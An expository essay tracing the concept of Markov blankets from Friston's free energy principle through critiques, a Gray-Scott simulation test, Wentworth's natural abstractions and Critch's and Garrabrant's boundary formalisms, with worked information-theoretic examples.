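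The sensory/active split is essential to the path version, where it is part of the reason the blanket exists. A blanket state that both sides influenced directly would be a collider, and its factor would couple the two histories. In the steady-state version, the split mostly labelled two directions of influence.

In the path version, internal states can still be read as beliefs. Each history of the blanket corresponds to a most likely internal history and to a probability distribution over external histories. The path version also distinguishes between kinds of things, including "strange" things, whose actions affect their interior only through their senses. The paper suggests that this kind may be suitable for describing agents.

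Ramstead grants that Raja and colleagues are largely right about the limits of the steady-state version, but replies that it is only one of several. This seems a fair defence of the wider theory, but it doesn't defend the 2013 claim. A path blanket needs no steady state, so it drops part of Friston's original meaning. It also requires far more information, because knowing a membrane's present condition is not enough to know the blanket. Work on detecting blankets, including the algorithm in Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), has since adopted the path version.

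### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues asked what would follow if a system does have a blanket, in whichever version. They argue that the literature on the free energy principle uses one name for two things: a Pearl blanket, which belongs to a model and need not correspond to anything physical, and a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

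Pearl blankets and Friston blankets involve different ideas of who does the inference. With a Pearl blanket, a scientist uses a model to draw conclusions about a system, which Bruineberg and colleagues call inference with a model. With a Friston blanket, the system itself draws conclusions about its surroundings, which they call inference within a model.

The mathematics of conditional independence covers only the first case. If the modeller in the sprinkler example adds a timer through which the season controls the sprinkler, the timer replaces the season in the sprinkler's blanket, even though the garden hasn't changed. So to treat a blanket as a real boundary, one has to assume that the model contains the right variables at the right level of detail, that the variables chosen as "internal" belong together as a thing, and that independence in the model reflects a separation in the world.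 These assumptions may well be true of a cell, but the evidence for them would have to come from biology, because conditional independence in the model doesn't depend on whether they are true.

In one of the commentaries published with the paper, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pointed out that finding a Friston blanket first requires a full description of the system. To test whether two sets of states are independent given a third, one needs the joint distribution of all of them, or the equations that generate it. The investigator must therefore have already decided what the system's variables are and how they behave. This greatly weakens the hope of using blankets to locate the things in an unfamiliar system. One could still search through many candidate partitions of known data, but someone would already have chosen which variables to record.

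In their commentary, Aguilera and Buckley argued that the constant feedback between organisms and their surroundings makes even Pearl blankets, the statistical kind, unusual. If so, there is often no Pearl blanket from which to infer a Friston blanket.

Ramstead's argument in the reply to Raja and colleagues is probably the best answer on Friston's side. Ramstead argues that in physics, to be a thing is to be separable from everything else, which in classical physics means some degree of conditional independence from the environment. On this view, the link between blankets and real things comes from what a thing is, rather than from an arbitrary addition to the mathematics. The argument gives a reason to expect that real things have blankets, but much less reason to think that whatever has a blanket is a real thing. A method for finding boundaries would need the second claim. Ramstead also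 proposes to read "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked", because the states of the heart are external to the brain. This makes the theory more flexible but loosens the connection between a blanket and the surface of a body.

### A test on self-replicating chemical spots

Most of this dispute relied on small systems of equations. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested for blankets in something more like a population of organisms. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface: a substrate, which flows in steadily from outside, and an activator, which consumes the substrate to make more of itself. John Pearson showed in 1993 that the activator can form spots that grow and divide. When crowded, the spots also compete for substrate and die.

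For each spot, Pearson took the average activator concentration in the core as the internal state and the average in a ring just outside the boundary as the external state. The blanket was the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the boundary. Substrate flowed in and activator flowed out in every one of about 96,000 observations. Pearson doesn't count this apparent sensory/active split as strong evidence, since a spot is by definition a place with much activator and little substrate.

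The interior and exterior had a correlation of about −0.24. Conditioning on flux weakened it to between −0.18 and −0.19, which removes only 38–40% of the shared variance, whereas a perfect blanket would remove all of it. The result was consistent across one long run and three sets of independent runs, with about 1.5 million observations in all.

Correlation captures only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated the conditional mutual information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

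| What is known | Dependence between interior and exterior (nats) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.075 |
| flux across the boundary | 0.130 |
| concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the flux increased the dependence in all 20 subsamples. Pearson's explanation is that flux is a collider. It depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so once the flux is fixed, a higher concentration on one side requires a higher one on the other. The concentrations at the boundary are a better candidate for a blanket and are closer to Friston's own example of a cell's surface. Knowing them reduced the dependence by only about a fifth.

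Pearson checked more ordinary explanations, such as crowding, the age and size of the spots, and the method of drawing their boundaries, but none accounted for the result. A second way of identifying spots gave a much weaker linear correlation in one version, but conditioning on flux still raised the nonlinear dependence from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

A thicker blanket did work. Pearson conditioned on the flux together with a summary of the chemicals in a band around the spot, and measured the dependence between the interior and the region beyond the band. With no band, the dependence was 0.173 nats, higher than before because Pearson measured the exterior slightly differently. It fell to roughly zero with a band about as wide as the spot's radius. This supports Friston's original intuition that short-range forces screen distant things off from each other.

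But it does not set the spots apart from the rest of the surface. When Pearson repeated the test on disks of the same size where there was no spot, a band two-thirds as wide was enough to screen them off. These blankets seem to come from diffusion, and one can draw them around any patch of the surface.

Pearson also computed a variational free energy for the spots. It rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, as one might hope to see in a living thing. A simple measure of how much a spot's profile differed from the average gave almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. The model's equations contain nothing that computes beliefs, so a free energy that rises and falls this way is not evidence that a system performs inference.

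The test has several limits. Pearson reduced the interior and exterior to one average each. This cannot have created the leftover dependence, because summarising two things separately can only lose information that they share. Summarising the blanket could have created it, however. Pearson reduced flux and boundary concentration to two numbers each per spot, and a fuller description of the same thin boundary might screen the interior from the exterior better. The simulation also covers only one setting of one chemical model, and it is deterministic, while Friston's theory assumes random fluctuations. Pearson measured the interior, exterior and blanket at the same instant, so the results count against thin steady-state blankets but leave path blankets untested.

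## Blankets as cuts through a causal graph in natural abstractions, from 2021

While Friston's group and its critics argued over which physical systems have Markov blankets, John Wentworth began using the term in his work on abstraction to mean a cut through a causal graph, which an analyst may draw wherever it is useful. He wanted to know what information gets through a long series of such cuts.

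### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary of a system that leaves out most of its detail. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world allows small summaries, and that many learners, including people and AI systems, would arrive at roughly the same ones. In their 2023 review *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It doesn't need to track each of the cat's hairs, because noise wipes out their effects before they reach the mouse.

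The hypothesis matters for alignment because people mostly care about high-level things, such as their families, and not about particular arrangements of particles. If an AI system forms the same high-level concepts as people, it should be easier to find those concepts inside the system and direct it towards them.

Wentworth proposed that a natural abstraction keeps the information that is relevant far away. His 2021 Telephone Theorem describes what that information must be like.

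### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth models the physical world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and small errors add up until little of the original remains. A thermometer some distance from a hot toaster can detect its heat only through the air between them. One can divide that air into layers around the toaster, each of which passes a "message" to the next.

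Each layer is a Markov blanket made up of the values carried by the arrows that cross a cut through a causal graph of the low-level physics. Given those values, the variables on one side of the cut are independent of those on the other. Choosing a blanket this way avoids the trouble with colliders. Any path between the two sides includes an arrow that crosses the cut, and the variable at its tail can't be a collider on the path because the arrow points away from it. Knowing the variables at the tails therefore blocks every path. The flux in Pearson's chemical spots was not guaranteed to block every path in this way.

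The cut can also run through time. Wentworth's example is a box that someone closes and later opens. Its blanket is the walls over the whole period and the state of the box at the moments of closing and opening. This is close to a path blanket, so the objection that a blanket's present state is not enough does not apply to it.

Now call the original message M₀ and the successive blankets M₁, M₂ and so on. Each blanket cuts off all the earlier ones from the rest of the graph, so M₀ can affect a later blanket only through the ones between. Mutual information with M₀ can then only stay the same or fall:

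I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A sequence that never rises and cannot go below zero must level off. Suppose that it has done so, and relabel two neighbouring blankets as M₁ and M₂. They now hold the same information about M₀, so anyone trying to infer M₀ would reach the same answer from either:

P(M₀ | M₁) = P(M₀ | M₂)

for every pair of values that can occur together. Let f₁ be the function that turns a value of M₁ into a probability distribution over M₀, and let f₂ do the same for M₂. The condition becomes

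f₁(M₁) = f₂(M₂)

Wentworth calls a quantity a deterministic constraint if one can compute it from either blanket alone and always get the same result. Only information carried by such quantities survives in the limit.

Suppose, for example, that each message consists of two bits. At each step, the first bit is always copied correctly, and the second flips 10% of the time. After one step, the second bit carries about 0.53 bits of information about its original value. After two steps it carries 0.32, and after ten it carries less than 0.01. The first bit still carries its full bit of information, and it is the quantity that is always the same in neighbouring messages.

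In Wentworth's physical example, a sealed box of gas, the blankets are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about individual molecules. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for long-term prediction, and these are the quantities people use to describe a gas.

### Copying string

Information can also survive when no two neighbouring blankets agree exactly. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old piece and throws the old one away. Each cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The person then does the same with each new piece, and keeps repeating the process. Each generation of strings is a blanket between the earlier generations and the later ones.

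In the first round, the average of the two strings has an error of σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. The second round adds four new errors, whose average has variance σ²/4. The total variance is then σ²/2 + σ²/4 = 0.75σ², which gives an error of about 0.87σ. In general, the error of the average after n rounds is

σ √(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

| Rounds of copying | Strings | Error of any one string | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
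| 1 | 2 | 1.00σ | 0.71σ |
| 2 | 4 | 1.41σ | 0.87σ |
| 3 | 8 | 1.73σ | 0.94σ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.16σ | just under 1.00σ |
| in the limit | unlimited | grows without limit | σ |

Any single string eventually gives no useful information about the original length, but the average remains as good as one measurement with error σ. By the tenth round, the averages of neighbouring generations typically differ by only about 0.03σ, but they are never exactly equal, so the deterministic constraint holds only in the limit. Wentworth suspected that all constraints of this kind depend on averaging out independent errors.

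### What the blanket does here

For Friston, a blanket separates a thing from its surroundings. Wentworth's theorem applies to any nested series of cuts, whether or not they follow the surface of an object such as a toaster. A snapshot of a gas, for example, separates the past from the future, not an inside from an outside. In Bruineberg and colleagues' terms, these cuts are Pearl blankets.

These blankets also have no sensory or active part. Influence may cross a cut in one direction or both, and the theorem does not depend on which.

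The two theories share one piece of mathematics, in which each state of the blanket corresponds to a probability distribution over what lies on the other side. Friston treats this distribution as the interior's belief about the outside world. In the toaster example, it describes what an observer could infer about the toaster by measuring the air, and nothing inside the toaster does any inference.

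Wentworth was interested in how living things represent the world, but he treated that as a separate question. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he described how the bacterium *E. coli* follows a trail of sugar using sensor molecules on its surface. Biologists speak of the cell as having goals and a model of its environment, and he wanted a way to derive such descriptions from the cell's low-level dynamics. This is very close to Friston's question about cells, but Wentworth's account uses neither blankets nor free energy. He described abstraction as "mostly about the structure of the world". He did not defend blankets as a way to mark off agents until later.

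### Does the summary depend on where one cuts?

One drawback of being free to draw blankets anywhere is that a different series of cuts may give a different abstraction. Jenner and colleagues point out that the Telephone Theorem requires a notion of "far away", and that the choice of blankets supplies it.

Wentworth had already worked on this problem in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, where he proposed that a good abstraction is information one can recover from many places. For example, one can estimate the speed of a spinning gear from any small patch of its metal. To find such information, one discards a variable's value, draws a new value that fits all the others, and repeats this many times with different variables. This soon erases the motion of any single atom but preserves the gear's speed, because the rest of the metal still determines the speed whenever one replaces a patch.

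Wentworth argued that distant parts of the system are independent given everything that survives this resampling. The claim applies to any series of nested blankets that do not overlap. The blankets still define distance, but the same summary now works for all of them. Jenner and colleagues summarised his proof sketch but did not formalise it, so they were not sure that the claim can be proved.

It is difficult to decide when to stop resampling. If a stick's length is known only from n measurements with error σ, each round of resampling moves the estimate by about σ/√n, and after roughly n rounds the original length is lost. In a finite model of this kind, all the information eventually disappears. Wentworth therefore considered infinitely large models and left mathematicians to work out how to take the limits.

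Resampling also leaves the choice of variables open. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. The particles' positions contain redundant information, since either one reveals which side both particles are on. Physicists also describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these variables may contain no redundant information.

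Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred way to divide the world into variables, because influences are local. It makes little sense to define variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and how one describes each patch internally then shouldn't matter. Jenner remained doubtful, since a centre of mass mixes distant particles and is still a reasonable variable. Wentworth's reply seems adequate for air around a toaster, where the patches are easy to specify, but it is less helpful for data that come without a map of what influences what. In their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, Jenner and colleagues note this problem for images of handwritten digits. The writer's intention and style affect all the pixels but are not among the recorded variables, so there is no sparse graph to cut. Korbak and colleagues had raised a similar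 point about the full description that a search for Friston's blankets requires.

### What the theorem does not prove

The surviving information need not be a small summary. The function fₙ gives the probability distribution of the original message given the nth blanket, and the theorem places no limit on how complicated that distribution is. The theorem also applies to a chain that preserves every detail. Wentworth had written that the existence of small summaries was "basically proven", but after the review he agreed that this was too strong. The lack of a proof is a considerable gap, because the natural abstraction hypothesis is largely about small summaries.

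Jenner and colleagues also objected to the infinite limit. One of Wentworth's own examples of a good abstraction is the speed of a gear, which matters to someone standing a few feet away. The limit, taken literally, would discard it, because noise would erase information about the speed long before that information reached another galaxy. Wentworth agreed too, and later said that the finite case had proved harder than he expected.

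Experiments have not yet made up for these gaps. According to the appendix, Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, but it "basically did not work". Wentworth reported better results with an image-generating network, but had not written them up by the time of the review.

### The Lightcone Theorem

Wentworth (2023) obtained an exact result for finite models in *The Lightcone Theorem*. He starts with a complete set of values X⁰ drawn from the model. In each round, he picks some variables, no two of them neighbours, and draws new values for them conditional on their neighbours' values. The result after T rounds is Xᵀ. Given X⁰, any groups of variables in Xᵀ that are at least 2T steps apart in the graph are independent.

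This is because new random values can affect variables only one step further away in each round. After three rounds, two groups six steps apart share no new randomness, so only X⁰ can connect them.

Markov blankets appear twice in this argument. The variables Wentworth counts as neighbours of a given variable are exactly its blanket under Pearl's recipe, so each new value depends only on that blanket. In the proof, he also imagines holding fixed all the variables at a certain distance from a region, which form a blanket around it. The theorem's statement no longer mentions blankets, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a series of them.

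The theorem does not yet give an abstraction, because X⁰ is as large as the system it is supposed to summarise. One still has to find the small part of X⁰ that affects Xᵀ. Wentworth left open how to approximate that part and how to represent it efficiently.

### Natural latents and the change to "mediation"

Wentworth developed the next version with David Lorell. A latent is a variable in someone's model that explains the observations without being one of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural over two observables X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

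- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. Widely separated chunks of the gas are nearly independent given the temperature, and one can measure it from any chunk. The equation from the Telephone Theorem is also part of the test for whether a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share the kind of quantity that equation describes and are independent given its value.

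Wentworth and Lorell use this to show when two agents can translate each other's concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that screens off one from the other. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's, because any latent that screens off X₁ from X₂ must contain all the information present in both.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially screens itself off from X₂, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₁ alone. Alice's latent must also be computable from X₂ alone, because Bob could have chosen X₂ instead.

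Any two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings, which counted as two different minimal blankets in Pearl's framework, are here the same latent in different units.

The theorem also covers approximate cases, which resolves much of the objection about infinite limits. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The second batch predicts the first batch's majority with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

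Mediation is defined by the same equation as a Markov blanket in the general sense, with Λ in place of b, but the paper doesn't use the term "Markov blanket". The different term seems appropriate because Λ need not lie between X₁ and X₂ or enclose either of them, just as the temperature of a gas is not a layer of the gas. The observables need not be separate in space or time either, although Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them that way. Alice and Bob still have to agree on how to divide the world into the variables X₁ and X₂.

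Wentworth and Lorell's other work on natural latents uses the same vocabulary. Some of it concerns a looser kind of natural latent, which the observables need not determine exactly. Suppose a mirror fogs and a person gets goose pimples below the same temperature. Either sign reveals whether the temperature is below that threshold, but not its exact value. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a looser latent exists, a strict one that the observables do determine, like the threshold variable here, also exists to a similar degree of approximation. They published a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. They found a new proof about a year later.

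The blanket is still something of a problem. Wentworth's (2025) annual research plan, *The Plan*, lists several things that natural latents leave unexplained. One is how to fill in the details of a small region from only the high-level summary. That would first require realistic values for the region's boundary, and nobody yet has a general way to generate them.

None of this work draws on Friston. The posts on the Telephone Theorem, redundancy and the Lightcone Theorem take the term "Markov blanket" from the study of causal models and do not mention him. The 2025 paper does not cite him either, and cites Pearl's book *Causality* for its diagrams.

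Wentworth's use of the term keeps only one of the five elements of Friston's meaning, conditional independence. It has no split between sensory and active states, no interior with beliefs, and no free energy. It also does not require the physical system to settle into a steady state. The Lightcone Theorem does involve equilibrium, since its resampling must start from the model's own distribution, but that resampling is a calculation on a model.

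## Critch's definition of a boundary, 2022

Wentworth's blankets have no inside and no direction, so they do not separate what an organism does from what happens to it. Critch had seen Wentworth present the idea at AI safety meetings, and thought a theory of decisions needed a blanket with separate parts for action and perception. He proposed one in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He hoped to apply it to eight alignment problems, including how to confine an AI system to a "box", how to build one that accepts correction, and how to penalise side effects.

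Critch defines a living system by four properties:

- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) It has a boundary, which approximately separates its interior (the viscera) from everything else.
- (c) The boundary has active features, which direct influence outward, and passive features, which direct it inward.
- (d) The boundary and viscera together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four properties.

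Critch calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". His examples include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border.

### Four factors and four missing arrows

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the next state depends on the past only through the present one. The state W_t covers every detail of the world at time t. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. This function and a distribution over starting states together determine a distribution φ over whole histories.

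Each world state then splits into four factors:

- **V**, the viscera;
- **A**, the active boundary, whose features the viscera mostly control and which one can interpret as actions;
- **P**, the passive boundary, whose features the environment mostly controls and which one can interpret as perceptions;
- **E**, the environment.

Together, the four factors cover everything in W_t without duplication, but they need not occupy separate regions of space. The same rule defines them at every moment, which became a problem for agents that move.

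In the causal graph, every arrow runs from one moment to the next, and four arrows are missing. The environment has no arrow to the next state of the viscera or the active boundary, and the viscera have none to the next state of the passive boundary or the environment:

| Next state of | May depend directly on | Must not depend directly on |
|---|---|---|
| V and A | V, A, P | E |
| P and E | A, P, E | V |

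If one reads "viscera" as internal states and "passive boundary" as sensory states, these are exactly the influences that Friston allowed in 2013.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch expects real boundaries to leak, so he measures how far the world departs from this graph:

Infil(φ) = Agg I( (V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

Exfil(φ) = Agg I( (P_{t+1}, E_{t+1}) ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t )

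I is conditional mutual information. Infiltration is how much information the environment provides about the system's next interior and actions once we know its present interior and boundary. Exfiltration is the corresponding quantity in the other direction. Agg combines the values from all time steps into one number, for example by taking their average or maximum.

Suppose the environment contains a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the next step the interior holds a copy that is right 90% of the time, and the passive boundary contains no information about the bit. Someone who knows only the system's present state has one bit of uncertainty about the interior's next state. Learning the environmental bit reduces this to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 split. Infiltration at this step is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

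If the bit instead reaches the passive boundary first, and the interior copies it from there with the same accuracy, the interior ends up with just as much information about the environment. But anyone who knows P_t learns nothing more from E_t, so infiltration is zero. Infiltration therefore puts no limit on how much an organism perceives.

The choice of Agg matters when leaks are rare, because an average over a long life would hardly be changed by a single stabbing. If the interior copies the bit directly in only one step out of a hundred, the average infiltration is about 0.005 bits, while the maximum is still 0.53 bits.

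The length of a time step also matters, although Critch doubts that it is crucial. In the second case, the bit takes one step to reach the passive boundary and another to reach the interior. An observer who records the world only every second step will see the interior respond to a bit that was not yet in the passive boundary, so infiltration is again 0.53 bits. The steps have to be short enough that nothing can cross the whole boundary in a single step.

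Critch writes that a perfect information boundary exists when both quantities are zero. This is slightly too strong. Suppose that at every step the same new random bit appears in both the interior and the environment. The present environment does not help predict the next interior, and the present interior does not help predict the next environment, so both measures are zero even though the interior and the environment always match. The causal graph rules out this case because it has no common cause for the two, but the formulas alone do not rule it out.

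Critch's conditions avoid the main difficulty with Friston's steady-state blankets, which is that the blanket's past can leave the two sides correlated. Infiltration can still be zero in such cases if the time steps are short, because it depends only on whether the environment helps to predict the *next* interior, given the present interior and boundary, so in effect Critch measures sparse coupling. If the two sides also have independent starting states and independent random influences, zero infiltration and exfiltration give a path blanket.

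### A decision rule that must keep itself true

The fourth property requires the system to make decisions. Critch represents these by a decision rule r, which takes the present viscera and boundary and returns probabilities for the next viscera and actions:

r : V × A × P → probabilities over V × A

The definition specifies only the rule's inputs and outputs, which don't include the environment. The rule might describe a system that updates its beliefs and then picks an action with high expected utility, or one that settles for a good enough action, which Critch thinks is more realistic.

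To measure how badly the rule predicts what the system does, Critch suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, among other options. A low error means only that the rule describes the system accurately, and the system may still make foolish decisions. Critch shows that an error of zero at every step requires zero infiltration. If the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over φ, the smallest error that any rule can achieve at each step equals the infiltration. In the first case above, a rule without access to the environmental bit can do no better than predict 50/50, and its average error is 0.53 bits.

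A rule can fit a system well over a long period only if the system's own choices don't make the rule inaccurate. For example, a rule describing how a bacterium swims towards sugar no longer describes anything if the bacterium swims into bleach and bursts. Critch admits that this requirement is "somewhat circular", since the system survives as a decision-maker by preserving the particular sense in which it is one. He justifies it by a selection effect. Systems that perpetuate themselves last longer, so we find more of them.

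This part of the definition seems too permissive because it includes rocks. A rock has an interior and a surface, and the rule that it mostly stays the same will describe it well for centuries. Critch could exclude rocks by saying more about which rules count as decisions, but he deliberately leaves that open. Friston had a similar problem with the petrified stone.

Critch also defines a "situation rule", which predicts the passive boundary and the environment without using information about the viscera. The rule can be perfectly accurate only if exfiltration is zero. It keeps working only if the environment remains hospitable, and Critch suggests this as a definition of a system's niche.

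The decision rule also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule leads Bailey to open its membrane, the exchange respects Bailey's boundary even though DNA crosses it. Infiltration alone does not capture this distinction, which matters for later proposals to define harm as infiltration.

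Critch conjectures that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting one another's boundaries. Mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everyone, so a norm stated in those terms should be easier to agree on than one based on somebody's tastes. He calls this speculation, but he thinks there is a theorem to be found.

### Where the definition came from

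Critch thought Friston's work was similar to his own, "at least superficially", but found Friston's writings "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action. So he built the mathematics "from scratch" on Pearl's causal graphs, which he found easier to use for questions about decisions.

After finishing a second draft, Critch learned of Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook *Active Inference* (2022). It contains a diagram nearly identical to his, in which sensory and active states separate a brain's internal states from external states. Parr and colleagues call this separation a Markov blanket and say that communities as well as organisms can have one. Critch had also treated communities as having boundaries.

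He found the similarity encouraging, and attributed it partly to how many people Friston had inspired. The similarity is weak evidence that the four-way division is the right one, because Critch knew of Friston's work, and anyone who combines Pearl's graphs with the familiar loop of perception and action is likely to arrive at a similar division.

### Is a living system a free energy minimiser?

Critch thinks the textbook makes a "crucial mistake" in assuming that a living system minimises free energy, and gives three reasons.

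One is that many organisms are better described as satisficers, which accept whatever is good enough, than as optimisers. The literature does use the language of optimisation. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes agents as optimising two functions, variational free energy and expected free energy. Expected free energy scores a plan by both how well its likely outcomes match the agent's preferences and how much the agent would learn.

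But active inference can describe a satisficer. Parr and colleagues describe a "comfort zone", such as the range of body temperatures in which a person can live. Suppose an animal's model gives equal probability to every temperature from 36 to 38 °C and almost none to any other. Surprisal is then the same throughout the range, and an animal at 36.2 °C has no reason to warm up. If the model instead has a bell curve centred on 37 °C, the same animal will try to reach 37 °C. So Critch's objection applies to particular models more than to the whole framework. Because the framework allows both models, it does not predict which kind of animal we will find.

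An organism might also settle for less because working out the best action takes a lot of computation. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) compares active inference with a theory of such cases, in which an agent maximises a given utility under limits on information processing. Active inference merges the agent's utilities and prior expectations into a single fixed distribution, so one cannot adjust them separately, and it is harder to tell whether an agent settles for less because it wants less or because its information processing is limited.

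Critch also objects that presuming "energy minimization" overlooks collective bargaining, through which organisms could save energy and use it for other goals. He links this to "Moloch", the writer Scott Alexander's name for competition that leaves all competitors worse off. Taken literally, the objection confuses physical energy with variational free energy. As Parr and colleagues explain, minimising variational free energy changes an agent's beliefs, not the particles of its body. An animal may burn a lot of energy running towards food and still reduce its variational free energy.

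A better version of the objection is that agents who each minimise their own free energy may miss gains they could make together. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, simulated such agents playing repeated games. In one, the Stag Hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst payoff. The researchers ran each set-up 50 times, always starting with 500 rounds of a more competitive game.

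Every run with three players ended with all three cooperating when the hunt required only two cooperators, and with none cooperating when it required all three. Playing the easier version first built trust and moved the group towards cooperation in the harder one. The agents' total expected free energy did not necessarily reach its minimum. Agents that each minimise their own expected free energy can therefore miss joint gains, as Critch feared, but they do not always. Agents that maximise utility can also get stuck in a Stag Hunt, so the problem is not specific to free energy.

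More recent work has not removed the problem. In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026), Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues prove that, under certain limits on rationality and information, the stationary points of a group's collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but all the players may be worse off than if they had cooperated. The paper also represents coalitions in a broad class of cooperative games, which is closer to what Critch had in mind.

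Critch's remaining reason is that organisms probably exist because they tend to perpetuate their functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise to their models of the world. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the standard reply, which is that surprise is relative to an agent's own model. If surprise had its everyday meaning, an animal could avoid it by sitting in a dark room until it starved, and Critch's objection would be strong. But natural selection has given most animals models in which hunger and thirst are improbable, so starving there would be very surprising.

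With surprise defined this way, the two positions are close. Parr and colleagues say that the acceptable range of states "stipulatively defines" what something must be to be that thing. Minimising surprise then amounts to remaining the same kind of thing, an account about as circular as Critch's own.

The two accounts still differ in that Friston's requires a distribution of states to persist, while Critch's requires a decision rule to persist. A sedated patient on a ventilator may have a normal temperature and heart rate while doctors and machines make all the decisions. The patient's body stays within its usual range of states, but the old decision rule no longer describes the patient's behaviour. A defender of active inference could count the patient's usual activities among the expected states, which would make the two standards agree. But Critch's standard refers to decisions directly,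 and he wanted a concept that could support respect for autonomy. He concluded that active inference was not "quite right for capturing respect for boundaries as a moral precept".

### Garrabrant on nodes, the split and time

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most detailed criticism from within alignment. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild had described agents without using a causal graph or a sequence of moments. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possibilities for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair. If the agent can lock a door or leave it open, and a burglar may or may not come, there are four pairs. Critch said his own formalism was much like a Cartesian frame extended through time, with the agent divided into boundary and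 viscera.

Garrabrant agreed with most of Critch's post. He had thought of screening off as symmetric between agent and environment, and he credited Critch with showing how much the direction of influence matters. He would still have changed three things.

Critch wanted the viscera, boundary and environment to be features of the world instead of sets of physical nodes. Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) explains the difference. One can divide a list of objects into those inside an agent and those outside it, or factor the set of possible world states into independent features. Every division of the objects gives a factoring of the states, but some factorings don't come from any division of the objects. For example, a world of two bits has four states, which one can describe by the first bit and the second bit, or by the first bit and whether the two bits match. Both descriptions are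 complete, but whether the bits match is not an object in the world.

This matters for things like genes, memes and algorithms, which have no obvious physical edge. Garrabrant expected such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones. He also argued that starting from a list of objects means starting "with half the problem already done", though he thought this argument was weaker than it sounds. His argument resembles the complaint that one needs a full description of a system before looking for a Friston blanket.

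Critch replied that he wanted the word "boundary" to cover both cases. Social boundaries, for example, are hard to express in terms of particles, but he thought one could often express them as Markov blankets in a more abstract space. He proposed saying "parts" for divisions of objects and "factors" for divisions of states, and Garrabrant agreed completely. Chris Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* quotes a later definition by Critch that explicitly allows abstract spaces, with a digital firewall as an example. Critch's formulas already apply to factors, so the disagreement was mostly about words.

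Garrabrant's second objection was to dividing the boundary into active and passive features. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment. These two parts could overlap. Critch answered that his definition already let the active part be a little passive and the passive part a little active, because it classifies a feature only by which side *mostly* controls it. One could determine this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an old draft, but still found a clean split unrealistic, since both sides or neither may control some features.

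A handshake shows why this affects the measurements. Suppose the strength of the grip is one bit, set by two independent fair bits: it copies one in the viscera 60% of the time and one in the environment 40% of the time. If we count the grip as active, the environment's share of control appears as 0.24 bits of infiltration. If we count it as passive, the viscera's share appears as 0.40 bits of exfiltration. Critch's rule gives the smaller leak here, but neither choice gives zero, so part of the measured leakage comes from forcing a shared feature into one category.

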